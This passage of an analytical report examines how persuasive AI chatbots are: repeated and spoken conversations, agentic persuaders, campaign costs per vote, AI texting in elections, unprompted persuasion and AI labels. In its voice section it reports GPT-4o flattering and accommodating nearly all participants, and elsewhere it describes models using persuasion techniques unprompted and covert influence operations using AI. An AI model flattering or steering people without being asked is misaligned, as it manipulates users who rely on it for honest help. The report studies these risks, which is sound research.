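| One week | 0.81 | 52 pp | 28 pp |
| One day | 0.97 | 332 pp | 45 pp |

The weekly and daily rows are probably too high even in the last column. If most of the loss in effect happens in the first few days, weekly conversations would retain little more than monthly ones. People may also hear the same arguments again, when they are no longer new. In the quiz experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues, AI's advantage over humans shrank as people interacted with the persuader repeatedly.

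If the constant-gain model holds, repetition would increase both persuasive effects and the rate at which they grow with compute. With r = 0.4, every effect is multiplied by 1.67, so a gain of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute becomes 3.1 pp. A 4 pp lead over a human persuader becomes 6.7 pp if the human can return just as often, though the ratio between their effects stays the same. A real persuader may do better than this by using what it learned last time to choose new arguments, or worse by irritating people when it returns.

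No experiment has tested this model. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Some of their participants discussed the same issue in more than one study, but the team didn't randomly choose who would do so. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few interactions are unlikely to change a strongly held view, and that researchers may need studies with many interactions over a long time to see what a persuader could do.

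The closest thing to such a study is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 770 Italian adults each had a ten-turn conversation with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how far it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments. The paper doesn't report how opinions moved from week to week.

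Even a full analysis of these data could not settle whether effects build up. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and stay on the subject, not to argue for a particular position, so there is no reason to expect opinions to have moved in one direction. The paper describes no control group. The final dataset includes 29% of the 2,644 people who registered, probably the more patient ones.

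A proper test would be affordable. One group could have two persuasive conversations a month apart, while another has the same schedule with a neutral chat replacing one of them. With the scatter assumed above, distinguishing a total effect of 10 pp from one of 14 pp would take about 280 people per group who complete the study, or nearly 1,000 recruits per group if the dropout rate is as high as it was in Italy. Finding where the total levels off would be much harder. In the simple model, the totals after the third and fourth monthly conversations differ by only 0.6 pp, and detecting that would take about 11,000 people per group.

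### Voice

If AI's lead over expert humans in text comes mainly from how fast it produces text, the lead should shrink in speech, which is much slower than an AI's typing. In the spoken experiment of *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o about feminism. The conversations averaged 10.4 minutes and about 1,310 words, or 126 words a minute. In the 2026 text contests, the models alone wrote about 1,900 words per conversation.

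Spoken conversations with GPT-4o still changed people's opinions in an experiment with 616 British participants. The team told the model to maintain either that feminism has not gone far enough or that it has gone too far, as long as the position was tenable, but did not ask it to persuade. Opinions moved towards the assigned side in both cases, but further for the pro-feminist one. Participants who talked to a model with no assigned position also moved in the pro-feminist direction. GPT-4o flattered and accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how they felt about the conversation but was unrelated to how far their opinions moved.

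The experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether voice is more or less persuasive than text. It may also underestimate what a spoken persuader could do, because its model merely held a position. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both formats. The 24 people in its audio group moved significantly more than people who had a control conversation, and so did those in two text groups of 32 and 106. That would leave only nine of the 171 participants for the control conversations if nobody took part in more than one group. The audio group also saw a live transcript. The study is far too small to rank voice against text, and there seems to be no experiment that compares spoken AI with skilled human speakers on the same issues.

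### Agents

Agentic persuasion is persuasion by an AI that acts over many steps or contacts, for example by choosing whom to approach, using tools or following up. The case that it has a higher ceiling rests almost entirely on argument. Kokotajlo's system that returns a week later with the next step of its case and Barnes's companion that gains influence over several months are both still hypothetical. No published trial appears to have given an agent a goal, a list of people and several weeks, then measured what those people believed or did. The shopping chatbots are perhaps the closest, since they helped people with a task while pursuing a goal of their own, but they dealt with each customer only once.

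Some researchers have tested persuasion with more than one AI. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants discussed their eating habits with a persuading AI while a second AI played another member of the audience, who was either persuaded or held out. Some groups began with a friendly introductory chat. In those groups, participants' attitudes changed by 0.625 points more on the study's scale when the second AI was persuaded than when it held out.

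A persuader working alone is the more relevant comparison for a ceiling. The persuader was 0.358 points less effective when joined by a holdout, who was visibly sceptical. A staged convert did not clearly help, since the condition with an icebreaker was about 0.27 points ahead of the lone persuader but not significantly so, and the one without was slightly behind. A campaign could use many converts, though, and nobody in this experiment met the persuader again.

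An agent may gain more from choosing its audience than from any improvement in its technique. In the 2025 conversation experiments, the average conversation moved people by 9.4 pp, but those who had initially disagreed moved by 15.2 pp. An agent that sought out opponents would gain an extra 5.8 pp per conversation, more than 13 times what personalised arguments added, although some of that gain arises only because opponents have more room to move. For petitions, the best targets were people who already supported the cause. Personal data may therefore be more useful to a persuader for deciding whom to talk to than what to say. The personalisation experiments could not detect this because the software assigned every participant to a conversation at random.

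## Influence outside paid surveys

The participants in these experiments engaged with a persuader because researchers paid them to. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain listed payment, consent forms and prior briefing among the ways the 2025 conversation experiments differ from a real campaign. A campaign first has to get people to read or reply, and most don't. Models could therefore become much more persuasive in surveys without changing public opinion much.

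### Reach and effect

As a first approximation,

total influence = number of people reached × average effect on each.

Suppose a state has 4 million voters. A campaign's chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points, but only 20,000 people agree to talk. A video advertisement moves its viewers by only 0.5 points, but 2 million people see it. Averaged over all voters, the chatbot shifts opinion by 0.05 points and the advertisement by 0.25, so the advertisement has five times the total influence despite being a twentieth as persuasive per person. A model that moved people by 12 points would raise the chatbot's total to 0.06, while talking to 100,000 people would raise it to 0.25, matching the advertisement.

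The formula is rough because the two factors aren't independent. People who volunteer for a conversation may be easier or harder to persuade than those who don't, and a tenth advertisement adds less than the first. The formula also leaves out what people would have encountered otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect of AI persuasion on society depends on what it replaces. If a chat that moves someone 10 points replaces a visit from the same campaign's canvasser that would have moved them 7, the campaign gains only 3.

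Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that messages differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness. The most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A widely seen message of average persuasiveness therefore usually has more influence than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

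The 2024 message experiment fits this argument, since a message two standard deviations above the average was only about 2.2 times as persuasive as the average one. The rating scale also limits persuasiveness, and reach has no equivalent limit. If a typical message moves people by 2 points, one a hundred times as persuasive would have to move them by 200 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

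By the same reasoning, gains from scale look modest. In the 2025 conversation experiments, a tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.83 percentage points, about a fifth of the effect of the largest uniformly tuned model. A campaign would gain about as much by getting a fifth more people to talk to the model, which is presumably far cheaper than training one with ten times the compute.

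Persuasiveness matters more when rival campaigns have the same reach, such as when they text the same list of voters. The side with the better model then has an advantage in every conversation. But if that advantage is 2 points and only 20,000 of the 4 million voters talk to both sides, average opinion in the state shifts by 0.01 points.

### What a conversation costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and puts a price on each. The same group later compared frontier chatbots on the minimum wage and college tuition.

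Two survey experiments compared chatbots with other political messages. In the first, 5,198 Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The chatbot did no better than the advertisements, and slightly worse on the five-point scale.

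Newer chatbots would probably have done better. The chatbot wrote a median of 258 words per conversation in the first experiment and 281 in the second, less than the average length of a single AI reply in the 2026 contests. The models were also instructed to listen and build rapport, an approach that worked poorly in the 2025 experiments.

To estimate the first step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, repeated this with an offer of $1 for taking part, and priced the same conversation on Prolific. They then assumed that each conversation had the effect they had seen about a month after the survey, when support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher.

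| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 offer | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because the calculation assumes that their whole survey effect would remain outside the survey, but that only 1% of the videos' effect would. The team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's survey effect would remain on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The team used the lowest, on the grounds that real campaigns often achieve very little and that experts overestimate persuasion. The next table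 applies the same percentage to both formats.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube advertisement, per vote | Chatbot on Prolific, per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 |

In each row the advertisement is about 48 times cheaper. It is reasonable to treat the two somewhat differently, since someone who types replies is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But even if conversations lose none of their effect outside the survey, the chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of theirs. The team also read transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less engaged or less persuadable than those on Prolific, so conversations probably do lose some of their effect. These choices favour the chatbots, which makes the paper's main conclusion safer, that in early 2025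 chatbots were not a much greater threat to elections than ordinary campaigning.

Reaching enough people is a further problem. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and win an estimated 21,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million adults responded at that rate, the conversations would win 57,000 votes, though Chen and colleagues think that may be too high because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other senders. The two methods have nearly the same effect per person who sees the advertisement. A 0.9% chance of a conversation worth 5 points comes to 0.044 points, compared with 0.05 for a YouTube viewer.

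Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation, at most 2% of the total. Almost all the money went on finding people to talk to, so cheaper computing would barely change the cost per vote. A larger model wouldn't change it much either. If a model were a fifth more persuasive but cost ten times as much to run, the cost per vote through unpaid Meta advertisements would fall from $74 to about $69. If instead twice as many people who saw the advertisement started a chat, it would fall to about $37.

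### Campaign texts

Campaigns now use conversational AI on real voters. In spring 2026, before a state Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts texted Wisconsin voters it had identified as undecided. The texts came from a virtual assistant that offered to answer questions and supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, who won easily. By the group's own count, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

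About 0.9% of recipients replied, close to the rate the academics got from their Meta advertisements. If the 10,000 people who replied had shifted as much as the survey participants did, the texts would have won about 500 votes, equal to 0.05% of the people who received one.

An effect that small is almost impossible to observe. A campaign could test its texts by randomly leaving some voters off the list and comparing the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points in vote share, it would need about 16 million people in each group, several times the number of voters in Wisconsin. If a new model doubled the effect, the campaign would still need about 4 million per group. Election results would therefore look much the same whether or not the models writing the texts had become more persuasive.

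Randomising the people who reply would work better. Half of the 10,000 could talk to an assistant that argues for the candidate and half to one that only tells them where and when to vote. If everyone answered a survey a few weeks later, the campaign could detect a difference of about 3 points, which is smaller than the 5-point effect that lasted in the academic experiment. The campaign would still have to correct for people who ignored the survey.

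The software came from Convos, whose co-founder Tom Carroll describes it as a modern form of grassroots organising. He says that, unlike ChatGPT, it relies only on information from the client. If so, it may have fewer facts to offer than the models in the experiments, which could draw on everything they had learned in training. That might make it more accurate and less persuasive, but this is a guess based on the vendor's description.

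Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes a company that trains an agent on a candidate's biography, policies and events, which the campaign supplies. The agent sends opening texts and answers replies. According to the article, a company would want to sell conversations because voters receive so many campaign texts that many ignore them, and because Apple has added filters that can keep such texts out of the main inbox. AI texting may bring in more replies at first because it is new, and then lose them as other campaigns copy it.

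Ahead of the November 2026 midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns across the country were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. This too shows that campaigns are using AI, but not whether it changes opinions.

Covert operations are even harder to assess. Hackenburg and colleagues write that covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, citing Anthropic's September 2026 threat report among their sources. They cite it as evidence that the practice exists and make no claim about its effect on opinion. An AI company can see what its users ask a model to write, but it usually can't survey the people who read it.

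Reach is also the easier factor for outsiders to limit. During the 2024 presidential primaries, New Hampshire residents received automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote. According to Urban Milwaukee, this prompted the Federal Communications Commission to make calls with AI-generated voices illegal. The rule makes it riskier to reach people with a fake voice, though it doesn't make the voice less convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would also limit reach.

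### Persuasion nobody asked for

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without having to be recruited. Even a very small effect per conversation could add up to a large influence if the models all leaned the same way, though much of that influence would cancel out if they leaned in different directions.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. The researchers turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums (on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations) into one-sentence questions. They then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The researchers gave the models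 minimal instructions in some conversations and told them to be persuasive in others. Another model labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeal was the most common, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting information from a particular angle), in 34.3%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies in mental health conversations, compared with 19.6% overall. The researchers also labelled 372 popular comments that people had written under the same posts, and 63.4% contained a technique. People used logical appeals less often than the models did (22.6%) and more often appealed to negative emotions or described their own experience.

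This doesn't mean that chatbots influence people in nearly every conversation, because even an ordinary explanation can count as a logical appeal if it gives a reason. The share was highest, at 82%, on questions from the forum for simple explanations, where people mostly want to understand something. The people in the conversations were simulated, and nobody measured whether opinions changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the labelling, was also one of the five models under test, though the researchers had checked its labels against their own on a small sample.

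The audit also can't show whether larger models influence people more, because techniques appeared in more than 99.9% of replies, leaving almost no room for the measure to rise.

Experiments with people, such as the conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* where GPT-4o had no assigned position, give better evidence that models can influence people without being instructed to. How much this happens in ordinary use is unknown, but it matters more for total influence than the results of any contest with debaters, because ordinary use reaches far more people. This influence also gives power to the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt public debate by choosing which positions its models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them.

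### Labels

Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. The evidence so far therefore suggests that labels are not an effective defence against persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that AI persuasion will limit itself.

The result was similar in conversations. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, half the chatbots introduced themselves as AI and the other half as another human participant. Immediately afterwards, the two groups' persuasive effects differed by 0.00 points on the five-point scale (standard error 0.033). The chatbots' total effect was 0.36 points, so disclosing that they were AI probably reduced it by no more than about a fifth. After five weeks the difference was still close to zero, but the confidence interval was wider relative to the remaining effect.

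These experiments tested only the effect on people who had already received the message. Outside a survey, a label might reduce a message's reach, since some people will delete a text as soon as they see that a machine wrote it. Convos co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some recipients are reluctant to talk to an AI, but that others are more inclined to reply and have longer conversations when they know they are talking to one. He called this anecdotal, and his company would benefit if it were true. A campaign could measure the effect on replies by disclosing the AI to a random half of the people it texts. At a reply rate of 0.9%, a list of 1.1 million people would be enough to detect a change of about 0.05 percentage points, or one reply in 18.
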